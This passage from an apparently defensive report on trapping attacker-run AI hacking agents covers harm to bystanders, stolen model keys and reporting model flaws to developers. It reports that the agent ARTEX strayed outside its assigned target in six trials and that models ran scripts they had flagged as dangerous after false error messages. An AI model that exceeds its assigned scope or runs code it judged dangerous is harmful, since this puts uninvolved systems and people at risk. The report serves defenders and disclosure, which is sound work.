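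A trap may also harm an innocent person. Its code runs wherever the agent executes its commands, and the attacker may have put the agent on a hacked computer that belongs to a hospital or a small business. If the defender shuts down that computer, the owner suffers a second attack. The defender might also destroy evidence that the police need.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes how some attackers run their agents on stolen model access, so the model may be on another victim's systems. A trap would not necessarily reach those systems, but it could expose the stolen keys to them if the attacker stores the keys with the agent. A defender who copied the keys would hold a third party's credentials.

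Even an agent under lawful control can end up in a decoy. In NebuSec's 36 trials, ARTEX went outside its assigned target six times, sometimes contacting real websites or cloud services. The agent that broke into WorkOS belonged to a researcher who had not meant to attack the company, so if WorkOS had used an active trap, the trap would have hacked that researcher.

### When the weakness is in the model

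Repairing ARTEX's container would help only ARTEX's users, but a weakness in DeepSeek or GPT-5.6 could affect any company that has built an email assistant or coding agent on the same model. Lawful users would then far outnumber criminals, and keeping the weakness secret to trap attackers would leave those users vulnerable to it. The finder should report it to the model's developer and, if it works on several models, also to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

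It is not always obvious whether the model or the harness is at fault. The git-dumper attack worked with both models because the flaw was in the tool. In Baldur's test, GLM-5.3 identified a script as dangerous but later ran it after a series of false error messages. The model may have a weakness that would also affect an ordinary coding agent, or ARTEX's instructions may have led it to continue. To investigate, a finder can repeat the attack with a different model in ARTEX, and then with GLM-5.3 in a different harness.

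In NebuSec's trials, some agents ran code they had identified as risky in order to get the credentials behind it. A company whose agent handles invoices or software updates would want to know if its model does the same. The 15 successes in 18 trials with GPT-5.6 (83%) are well above the 50% success rate that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires, although OpenAI could reasonably object that the worst consequences came from ARTEX's design.

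Unlike the maintainers of ARTEX's copies, a model's developer can also cut off criminals while continuing to serve everyone else. If a defender's decoys identify the model behind an attack, the defender can report the misuse to the model's developer along with any flaw. The developer can then repair the model for all its customers and close the attacker's account. This works only for models that the developer hosts.
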